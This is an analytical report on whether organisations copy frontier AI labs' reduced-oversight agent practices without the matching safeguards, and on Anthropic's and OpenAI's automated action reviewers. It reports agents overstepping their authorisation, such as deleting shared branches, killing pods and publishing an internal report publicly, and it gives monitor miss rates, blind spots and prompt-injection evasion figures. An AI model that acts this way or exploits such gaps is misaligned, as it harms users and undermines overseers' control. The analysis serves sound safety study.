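# Do less-equipped organisations copy frontier AI labs' deployment practices without the matching safeguards?

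## The claim, the actors and the safeguards in question

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. These frontier labs also use their own products heavily. They now let AI systems work through long tasks with fewer human approvals than before, review less AI-written code by hand, and release new models often. The labs point to safeguards that support these practices, including tests before release, automated checks on running systems, and staff who watch for trouble. Most organisations that use the same technology have far fewer such safeguards. The concern is that they will copy the labs' practices without the safeguards and cause harm.

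The claim has several parts, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one part for evidence of the whole. Separating them requires defining some terms first.

### Actors, practices and safeguards

Here, a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models and has its own evaluation, security and monitoring teams. A less-equipped actor is any developer, company, public body or individual that builds, releases or runs AI systems without comparable evaluation and monitoring. Size does not determine whether an organisation is less equipped. A bank with a large security department may have nobody who knows how to test an AI agent, while a three-person startup that subscribes to a lab's agent may get much of the lab's protection.

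Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, makes a similar distinction between institutions with mature software engineering, which can build agents that they can audit and move between suppliers, and institutions with fewer resources, which may come to depend on hosted systems that they can hardly inspect or replace. Such dependence has drawbacks, but it is a different problem from careless copying and may even protect against it, since a hosted system can come with its supplier's safeguards.

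A deployment practice is an established way of using AI, such as how much an agent may do on its own, how much of its work people review, or how often a developer releases models. A matching safeguard is the evaluation, automated check, isolation or monitoring that makes a given practice acceptably safe where it began. Most of a lab's safety measures are unrelated to any given practice. For example, if a lab stops asking its engineers to approve each command because software now screens the commands, the matching safeguard is the screening, not the lab's tests of whether its models help with biological weapons.

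### Agents, harnesses, prompts and system cards

Much of the argument concerns agents, a term with no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Anthropic needed a definition that was easier to count with for its usage research, so its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This report uses that looser definition, because even a system that follows a fairly fixed script can delete a database, but adds the requirement that the system act over many steps.

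Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, as a chatbot could, and pulls out the amount and the vendor. It then submits the claim through the company's expense system, which a chatbot could not do. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

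The difference lies largely in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and memory. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and from the platform, which is the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent. The harness can matter as much as the model. In one demonstration that Liu cites, putting the older model GPT-3.5 in a loop that let it revise its work raised its score on a set of programming problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. The harness also contains safeguards, so two firms can run the same model and face different risks.

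The oldest such safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an agent's next action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before every command and file change, which people find tiresome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two older ways to avoid the prompts. Users can put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, which is safe but laborious to configure. Or they can use bypass mode, which turns off all the prompts without adding an automated check in their place, and which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic has since added auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides whether most actions may run.

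Outsiders learn about a lab's safeguards mainly from its system cards, which are its published reports on a model's or agent's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Independent researchers also compile such information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents in categories that include autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. It focuses on the most widely deployed products, so a small firm's in-house agent is unlikely to be included.

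### How much an agent may do unasked

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT.

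- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does the searching while the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work but keeps asking for preferences and expertise; the user can pause it and request changes, though perhaps not take control.
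- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires a sign-off.
- At level 5 the user is an observer with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is therefore a design decision, separate from an agent's capabilities. This makes it a deployment practice, and an easy one to copy, because an organisation without the enormous sums needed to reproduce a lab's model may still be able to match its level of autonomy by changing one line in a settings file.

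The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a four-degree scale of autonomy adapted from aviation. A system with no-action autonomy only makes recommendations. A system with low-action autonomy acts if a human agrees, one with medium-action autonomy acts unless a human vetoes, and one with high-action autonomy acts without human involvement. The OECD kept the four degrees in a 2026 working paper on agents, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press article by PPC Land. The degrees fit single actions better than whole working relationships. For example, a level 4 agent that books train tickets but asks before it spends more than a hundred dollars has high-action autonomy for tickets up to that price and low-action autonomy for more expensive ones.

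Both scales measure human involvement and leave out safeguards. Claude Code, for example, takes nearly every step without asking in both auto mode and bypass mode. Both modes therefore sit at around level 4, or at the OECD's medium or high degree depending on whether anyone is watching, even though a classifier vets the agent's actions in auto mode and nothing vets them in bypass mode. *TrustX*, which adopts the five levels, adds that higher levels require more rigorous controls, but this is advice, and other evidence is needed to establish whether the controls are in place.

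### The claim in four premises

Let X be a deployment practice and S its matching safeguard. The claim is then:

1. Frontier labs pair X with S.
2. Others adopt X because the labs did.
3. They adopt X without S or an equivalent.
4. X without S is more dangerous than what they would otherwise have done.

The claim holds only if all four conditions are true of the same practice and the same adopters. Evidence that labs influence how firms review code, combined with evidence that hobbyists run agents without isolation, does not establish it.

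Premise 1 would be false if the labs ran X without S, or if S did not work. There might still be considerable danger, but the copiers would be reproducing the labs' practice faithfully, including its faults, and the remedy would have to begin at the labs. Auto mode is at least paired with a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that the company's own staff work under the same classifier by default, though how well the classifier performs has to be tested.

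Evidence that the adopters would have taken up X anyway would refute premise 2. They might have done so before the labs, or a common cause might have led both to adopt it. Experience with the tool is an obvious candidate. When Anthropic examined Claude Code use, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Growing familiarity could produce that increase without imitation, though the figures cannot exclude that the experienced users had also read about how lab engineers work. Separating imitation from other explanations takes theory and careful attention to timing. The labs do want others to follow them in some respects. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* expresses the hope that the framework will help establish emerging standards. This shows that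 Anthropic intends to influence others, not that it has succeeded, and the practices it hopes to spread there are safeguards.

Premise 3 fails if S comes with X, or if the adopter has something else that does the same job, even if it doesn't resemble S. For example, an agent with no prompts and no classifier, on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value and has no network connection, may be safer than a supervised agent on a company server. In a sample of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from customers' own systems, Anthropic judged that 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. These figures make a general absence of safeguards unlikely, but having one kind of safeguard is a much lower bar than having protection equivalent to the lab's. Claude made the judgments and could not see protections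 outside the traffic. The sample also does not separate well-equipped customers from the rest, so premise 3 remains open for less-equipped customers, who matter most here.

Premise 4 is a comparison, and people tend to get the baseline wrong. An unsupervised agent should be compared with whatever that firm would really have done otherwise, not with an engineer who studies every command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions already start in bypass mode. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness by itself, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Where approval has become a reflex, removing it reduces safety only a little. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that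 could earn money on its own after one simple approval carries risks close to those of an agent that needs no approval. Dropping S does the most harm when the firm would otherwise have kept its agent at level 1, or not used one. A fair comparison that found such firms no worse off would refute premise 4.

### Three neighbouring claims

The spread of dangerous capabilities is a separate problem. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, may give a malicious user abilities that only labs had before. The copying claim is about habits, mostly among people who mean well. A firm can adopt a reckless habit even with a mediocre model, although the model's capability still affects how bad the result is.

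The claim is also distinct from racing, in which two labs with full safety teams may each cut their testing short for fear that the other will launch first. Those labs have the safeguard and choose to use less of it. Racing can worsen the copying problem by setting a bad example, but a treaty between the racers would not help a small company that has no testers.

Companies may also move to places with weaker rules. A developer that relocates to escape a testing requirement knows which safeguard it is avoiding and is not copying anyone. Legal coordination between countries is the natural response to such moves. When a firm copies a practice without learning which safeguards accompanied it, making those safeguards cheap or building them into the product may be enough.

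### Four test cases

Suppose a startup turns on a vendor's automated check and stops approving commands by hand. Anthropic reports that Garner Health did much the same when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The lab's practice has spread, perhaps because of the lab, but the same setting turns on both the practice (X) and the safeguard (S), so premise 3 fails. Premise 4 may also fail at the payroll company Gusto, where irritation with prompts had been pushing engineers toward bypassing checks entirely. However, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a startup that ignores this advice has adopted only part of the safeguard.

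A second startup, the kind most people have in mind, runs an open-source agent on its own servers with the approval prompts off. Premise 3 holds if the agent can reach anything valuable and nothing screens its actions, but not if the firm has isolated the agent properly. We can't tell from the configuration why the prompts are off. The founders may have seen lab engineers leave agents running overnight, or they may have got tired of approving each action. If they would otherwise have approved actions without reading them, turning the prompts off adds less danger than the setting alone suggests.

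If a firm gave its agents wide freedom before any lab did, premise 2 fails on chronology alone, however dangerous the firm's conduct. Such a firm is plausible. Feng and colleagues list Devin, from the startup Cognition, beside OpenAI's Operator among the product releases that fed enthusiasm for autonomous agents, and they grade Operator only at level 2. The list shows that frontier labs were not the only companies releasing such agents, though it does not establish who moved first or whose agent had more freedom. Labs may even have followed startups. Later approval from the labs would bring the firm under the claim only if the firm would otherwise have given up the practice.

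In the last case, a model developer releases every month because its rivals do. Competitive pressure counts as influence under premise 2, which requires only that the labs' conduct caused the adoption. Whether the case fits the claim therefore depends on who the developer and its rivals are. If the developer has testing teams like those of its rivals, this is a race between similarly equipped developers. If the rivals are other small developers, the labs may have had no part in it. The claim fits only a less-equipped developer that is keeping pace with frontier labs, and even then one has to find out whether it tests each release. A missing system card is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a developer can test without publishing the results. Premise 4 also has to be shown, since twelve small updates a year may carry less risk than one large one, provided that somebody checks that they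 are small.

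## How to tell copying from independent adoption

Premise 2, that others adopt a practice because the labs did, is the hardest of the four to check because two organisations that behave alike leave much the same evidence whether or not one influenced the other. Since at least the 1970s, sociologists and management researchers have studied how practices spread, mostly in hospitals, schools and large companies. Their work gives reasons to expect copying and some evidence about what gets lost when a practice is copied, but it also shows how easy it is to mistake independent adoption for copying.

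### Why organisations copy each other

Organisations in the same line of work tend to grow alike, which sociologists call isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), attribute it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what works and imitate an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and ideas of good practice. The article's hypotheses link growing similarity to dependence on concentrated resources, to vague goals and poorly understood technology, and to professionalisation.

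AI agents meet these conditions to some degree. A few labs supply the best models, hardly anyone knows how much freedom an agent should have, and engineers take habits from job to job. But the pressures probably differ in whether they pass on safeguards along with the practice. A regulator that makes hospitals change how they use agents is likely to require specific controls too. An engineer who leaves a lab for a startup knows, or can find out, which checks the lab relied on. A manager who has only heard that lab staff leave agents running overnight doesn't know about those checks, so copying without safeguards is most plausible when the copying is mimetic and done from a distance.

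Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, further divide imitation into three kinds. Frequency imitation is copying very common practices, trait imitation is copying organisations with certain features, such as size or prestige, and outcome imitation is copying what seems to have worked for others. They tested this distinction by examining which investment banks companies hired to advise on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. All three kinds occurred, independently of one another. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation but only some forms of trait and outcome imitation, and companies copied on the basis of outcomes only when those outcomes were highly salient.

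Of the three, trait imitation fits the claim about frontier labs most directly. A startup that turns off permission prompts because every other startup has done so is copying other startups. The labs may still have influenced its choice by starting the trend, but showing this requires tracing the practice back to them. The result about salience bears on the safeguards because outsiders can see that a lab ships features quickly with unattended agents, but not when the lab's classifier stops an agent from deleting a database. If firms copy what visibly works, they will copy the speed first. This extrapolates far from the choice of a banker, so it is a reason to look for the pattern but hardly evidence of it.

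Organisations also copy for different reasons. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe know more. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep up with competitors or to limit the rivalry. A dental clinic does not compete with OpenAI, so if it copies OpenAI it presumably does so for information, whereas a small model developer could have either motive. The motive matters for remedies because a firm that copies for information may change course when it learns that the lab's practice depends on a safeguard, while a firm that copies to keep up may know about the missing safeguard and go ahead anyway.

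*Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review in the Academy of Management Annals, questions four common assumptions: that imitation is easy, that weak firms do it, that uncertainty promotes it, and that there is only one way to do it. The worry about copying AI labs relies on the first two. The second is doubtful here, since labs may also follow startups. The first is true of permission settings but not of a classifier that screens commands, which is harder to copy. That difference alone could produce many partial copies, even among careful organisations.

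Partial copies can also result from how a firm divides its work. *When mimicry leads to divergence* criticises diffusion models for treating each firm as a single actor that makes a yes-or-no choice. It looks to firms' internal structures and decision-making to explain why firms that face the same competitor copy different parts of its strategy. In a company where engineers choose an agent's settings and a separate security team handles isolation, the engineers can copy a frontier lab's settings without its isolation, even though nobody decided to drop that safeguard.

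### Adopting the form without the work

The best-known theory of partial adoption comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argues that organisations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not the structures help with the work. Meyer and Rowan call these structures myths, though a myth in this sense need not be false. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that such a structure starts as a solution to a widely perceived problem and becomes a "rationalized myth" once people widely believe it is the proper solution.

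An organisation gains legitimacy and resources by adopting the structure, but a general rule often suits its work badly, and close inspection would reveal the mismatch. The organisation therefore keeps the structure on display, lets the work vary with practical needs, and avoids comparing the two. This is decoupling, which means adopting the visible form of a practice without the work that makes it function. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders go along with this, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value.

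The theory fits the copying claim only partly. Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that display a respectable control and neglect it, but a firm that switches off its permission prompts displays no control. A better example of decoupling would be a firm whose written policy requires a human to approve every agent action, but whose employees approve them all without checking. This firm would tell a survey that it had a safeguard, and premise 3 would wrongly appear to fail. The theory also has some application to the loosened practice. Meyer and Rowan observe that using an accepted technology can mark an organisation as "appropriate, rational, and modern", and unattended agents may acquire that kind of prestige.

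Decoupling should be more common where an organisation's output is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan put organisations on a continuum, from those whose output customers can easily judge to those, such as schools and government bureaucracies, whose output is hard to appraise. A software company sits fairly near the first end, because customers complain when a program breaks. Its security is harder to judge, since a badly isolated agent looks just like a well-isolated one until something goes wrong. A company can therefore adopt safeguards mainly for show even if it is strict about its product.

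Their article is theoretical. They offer propositions for others to test and do not claim that decoupling does damage. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall, and argue that committed staff often make things work informally. For example, an engineer at a firm with no agent policy may keep the agent away from the customer database out of ordinary caution. Proof of decoupling would therefore support premise 3 without settling premise 4.

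### Quality programmes in American hospitals

The largest test of these ideas described here concerns total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance. American companies adopted TQM as they lost markets to foreign competitors. In *Partial Quality Management* (1995), Kolesar loosely dates the movement from an NBC television documentary about Japan's success. Kolesar credits American industry with considerable progress since then, but warns that flaws in how firms carried out the programmes were together "potentially lethal" to the movement's effectiveness.

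In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used survey and archival data to study TQM in more than 2,700 US hospitals. They examined how a hospital's date of adoption and its ties to other hospitals, through alliances or membership of the same hospital system, affected the form of its programme. They also examined how that form affected the hospital. Their key measure was conformity, or how closely a hospital's quality practices matched the normal pattern among other adopters.

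*Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's summary of the study, says the researchers expected later adopters to conform more than early ones. They also expected early adopters with more ties to other adopters to conform less, and late adopters with more ties to conform more. Greater conformity would be associated with more legitimacy and less efficiency. The results supported this account. Westphal and colleagues report that early adopters customised their programmes for efficiency gains, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form.

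This is good evidence that late adopters can take up a practice in a different form from early ones, and with different results. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the later hospitals adopted a standard package that fit their own work less well, rather than leaving out a safety component. If late adopters of AI agents also conform to the standard set-up, they would adopt safeguards if it included them by then, and would otherwise copy reckless practices.

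The hospital study also measured efficiency rather than accidents, and late adopters may have differed from early ones in ways that would have made them less efficient under any programme. It is also unclear how much a well-run programme achieved. Nine years later, Alexander and colleagues (2006) wrote in the Journal of Organizational Behavior that the effectiveness of hospitals' quality improvement efforts, especially for organisational performance, had yet to be documented.

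### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

A surgical technique from the same period is a closer parallel, and researchers could count the resulting injuries. In the late 1980s surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, guided by a camera, instead of one large cut. Patients recovered much faster, and within a few years this laparoscopic operation had become the usual one in the United States. It spread faster than thorough training, and many surgeons learned it in courses lasting only a few days. The characteristic danger was damage to the main bile duct, which a surgeon can mistake for the smaller duct that has to be cut.

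*A Prospective Analysis of 1518 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Southern Surgeons Club, 1991) recorded seven bile duct injuries, a rate of 0.5%. The rate was 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1% among later patients. *Open Cholecystectomy* (Roslyn, Binns, Hughes and colleagues, 1993) found bile duct injuries in about 0.2% of 42,474 operations of the older kind. A group's early patients therefore faced roughly ten times the risk of the older operation, while its later patients faced no more than that risk. Seven injuries are too few to fix the ratio precisely, but the contrast is too large to attribute to luck. The operation was the same throughout, but new adopters lacked experience, which they gained while their first patients faced the higher risk.

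*Surgical Rates and Operative Mortality for Open and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Maryland* (Steiner, Bass, Talamini and colleagues, 1994) reports that deaths per gallbladder operation fell by 33% after laparoscopic surgery arrived, but total deaths did not fall because the rate of gallbladder removal rose by 28%. Some patients were having an operation they would previously have gone without, so the right comparison was with no surgery for them and with the older operation for everyone else.

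Premise 4 needs the same care. An automated check may make each agent session safer than one where people approve prompts carelessly, but it may also lead a firm to run many more sessions. The surgical parallel is limited because the technique did not simply pass from rich university hospitals to poor local ones. Some of the American pioneers were surgeons in private practice. The important difference was experience with the operation, which money alone could not provide.

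### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence of influence

If a lab and a startup both turn off permission prompts, the startup may have copied the lab, both may have responded to a better model, or both may employ engineers who dislike prompts. Anyone who opens the menu can find the setting without copying anyone. Surgeons, by contrast, clearly learned keyhole surgery from one another, since thousands of them could hardly have invented it separately.

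In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) showed why we often can't separate these explanations by observing a group. In an endogenous effect, members respond to what the others do. In a contextual effect, they respond to what the others are like. In a correlated effect, they behave alike because they share traits or circumstances, not because they respond to each other. Only endogenous effects are copying in the sense of premise 2.

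A simplified version of Manski's model shows the difficulty. Let y be how freely a firm lets its agents act and z its experience with agents. Let m and Z be the averages of y and z across the firm's group. Suppose that

y = a + b·m + c·Z + d·z + e

where b is the strength of copying, c is the effect of being among experienced firms, d is the effect of the firm's own experience, and e is chance variation that averages to zero. Averaging both sides over the group gives m = a + b·m + (c + d)·Z, and so, as long as b is not 1,

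m = [a + (c + d)·Z] / (1 − b)

The group's average behaviour, m, is therefore a fixed function of its average experience, Z, so knowing m adds nothing to knowing Z. Strong copying can produce exactly the same data as no copying with a different value of c. Manski called this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which causes the other's movements.

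Copying from the labs is a little easier to identify, because a dental clinic has no effect on OpenAI's habits, so influence can run only one way, and the labs often publish the dates of their changes. But adopting a practice after a lab does is not proof of copying. Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, examined homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. If a hidden trait affects both whom people follow and how they behave, one person's past behaviour will predict a follower's later behaviour even with no influence between them. For example, an impatient founder may follow lab engineers who leave agents unattended and do the same six months later, and impatience could explain both. Adjusting for the firm's size and industry won't remove the problem unless it also accounts for the founder's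 impatience.

Economists address this problem by finding an event that changes one firm's behaviour for reasons specific to that firm, then checking whether its peers respond. No study appears to have done this for frontier labs and the organisations that might copy them. It also seems that no 2025 or 2026 study of AI adoption has followed a deployment practice from a lab to less-equipped adopters and tested whether the lab caused the adoption. For now, anyone judging premise 2 has to rely on indirect evidence.

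### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations do lead to different expectations about four things that outsiders can sometimes observe.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Stated reasons | After a lab's reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms copy the labs | Adoption follows a lab's disclosure, soonest among its close followers | The lab's phrases recur, including details useless to the copier | People name the lab or its staff | Some firms reverse too, although their tools are unchanged |
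| Models improve | Labs and others loosen control at about the same time, after a strong release | No shared text | People cite fewer errors | Little changes, unless the reversal reveals a fault in the model |
| Firms share a supplier | Adoption jumps when a default changes, only among that supplier's customers | Identical text comes from the supplier's template | People give no reason, or don't know about the setting | Behaviour changes only if the product does |
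| Similar firms choose alike | Adoption grows with each firm's own experience, sometimes before the labs' | Similar instructions appear in different words | People cite their own costs, deadlines or boredom | Nothing changes |

Timing is better evidence against copying than for it. A firm that adopted a practice before a lab did cannot have copied it from that lab. Adoption after a lab's disclosure is much weaker evidence of copying, especially when the lab describes the practice on the day it releases the model that makes it feasible. The useful cases are those in which months separate the disclosure from the release.

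Shared wording is the best evidence that a text was copied, as when people copy agent skills (reusable instruction files) between projects. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence, because two people rarely invent the same wrong file path independently, whereas they may well write the same sensible sentence. However, a lab and a startup may both have taken the text from a third party, so its history matters as well as its content. A language model can also write near-identical instructions for two strangers, in which case they share a supplier but neither copied the other.

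The reasons people give for adopting a practice are the least reliable evidence of whether they copied it. According to Meyer and Rowan's theory, a manager can make a decision seem legitimate by naming a respected organisation, even if the manager had other reasons for it. Managers may also prefer to present imitation as their own judgement. Reasons that people wrote down before the decision, such as when discussing a proposed settings change, are better evidence than answers to a later survey.

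A lab's reversal of a practice would be the most informative event, but only if the reason were specific to that lab. If a lab restored approvals because an agent had wiped a database, other firms would learn of the danger, and even those that had never copied the lab might tighten their controls. Labs are also suppliers, so a new default in Claude Code would change its customers' behaviour directly. The cleanest test would be a lab that reintroduced approvals for its own engineers, perhaps because of a legal dispute, but left its product unchanged. If other firms did not follow, that would be only weak evidence against copying, because a firm that copies to keep pace might wait for its competitors to move, and one that had reorganised its work around unattended agents might find it too hard to go back.

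## Replacing approval prompts with automated checks

During 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that a classifier, instead of the user, approves most of what the agent does. OpenAI built a similar check for Codex, its programming agent. Both companies explained how their checks work and published failure rates, so for this practice we can estimate how much protection an organisation loses if it removes approval prompts without adding a check.

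### How the default changed

Users were already accepting nearly all permission prompts, 93% in March and 97% by August. Anthropic also found that in June 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered every command. For another 43% it covered programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which is almost as permissive. Nearly half of these users therefore no longer got prompts for the commands most able to do damage.

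Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the alternative, auto mode, on March 24 as a preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in from early June, and that auto mode became generally available on July 10. Users had to choose auto mode until August 14, when it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

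Enterprise customers, and those who pay by use through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, kept manual approval in August so that their administrators could review the change. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode for them too, as of September 25 for cloud providers and September 28 for all remaining plans (Anthropic, 2026). In the other Claude apps, Enterprise administrators were still to receive an email before the default changed.

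According to Anthropic's documentation, a session still starts with manual approval if an administrator has turned auto mode off, if the model or the software is too old, or if the organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Scripted runs, with nobody at the keyboard, also start in manual mode. In these runs, the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance.

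Anthropic also relaxed its advice on isolation. In March it still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment. Its later guide, *Choose a permission mode*, lists the isolation that auto mode needs as "None" and treats a sandbox as extra protection. Two firms that followed Anthropic's advice a few months apart could end up with different safeguards.

### What happens to a command in auto mode

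In one entry in Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out a batch by pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, a command like this goes through the following steps.

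1. Claude Code compares the action with the rules that the user or the organisation has set. A rule can forbid an action, force a prompt or approve the action in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest advance approvals, such as a blanket permission to run Python, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the riskiest commands.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder goes ahead without a check, apart from some protected files. Programmers can usually inspect and undo such edits.
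3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. In the March design, a quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons through the case before it decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the action in question.

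The branch deletion would fail at step 3, because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. To authorise a dangerous action, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only one action. The classifier also enforces users' restrictions, so if a user has said not to deploy anything before a review, it blocks deployments that the default rules would allow.

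The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple look-ups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, because they could contain hostile text from a web page or file. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. Anthropic accepts that withholding this information makes some actions harder to judge. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

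By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside parties, production deployments, and merging code that no human has approved. It lets the agent install software that the project already lists and upload work to the project's own repository, subject to checks on the content. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped an agent at the company that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software). The agent had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead.

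Two features of the product limit the spread of looser settings. The classifier blocks Claude from launching another agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox. Claude Code also ignores instructions to use bypass mode in a project's own settings files, so copying someone's project does not turn on bypass mode.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its automated check for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files only in a specified folder and has no network access. It must request permission to do anything beyond that. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers those requests in the user's place (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox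 keeps the same limits.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask in the other three. The drop from 720 interruptions to three is in line with the company's estimate that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with auto-review.

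OpenAI's reviewer gets a fuller record than Anthropic's. It receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up itself. It should therefore be better able to trace where a job number came from, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, whereas Claude Code responds to repeated refusals by going back to asking the user for approval.

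In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. It also refused 99.3% of actions in three classes of prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent. That figure fell to 90.2% when further classes were included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional cases were too minor to block. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They warn that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox and offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

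Premise 1 holds at both companies, because each pairs the looser practice with a safeguard and works that way itself. By late April, most of the Codex desktop app's use inside OpenAI, measured by the text it processed, ran under Auto-review. But the two companies' safeguards differ in how much protection they provide. A firm that turns off Claude Code's prompts and doesn't use the classifier loses one layer of protection, or two if it had followed the March advice on isolation. A firm that puts Codex into Full Access mode loses both the isolation and the reviewer, because that mode removes the sandbox along with the prompts.

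### What the tests found

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran or commissioned all the tests of auto mode described here. The tests are still worth considering because the company published some unflattering figures, but it chose what to measure.

The classifier's worst result dates from March, when it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The first pass alone missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second pass cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, though it described the result as "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every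 action carefully. It has since changed both the classifier's rules and the model behind it, so today's rate may differ.

In the central experiment, run in the summer, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything harmful. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It would have allowed only six of the commands that the testers caught. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed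 flat.

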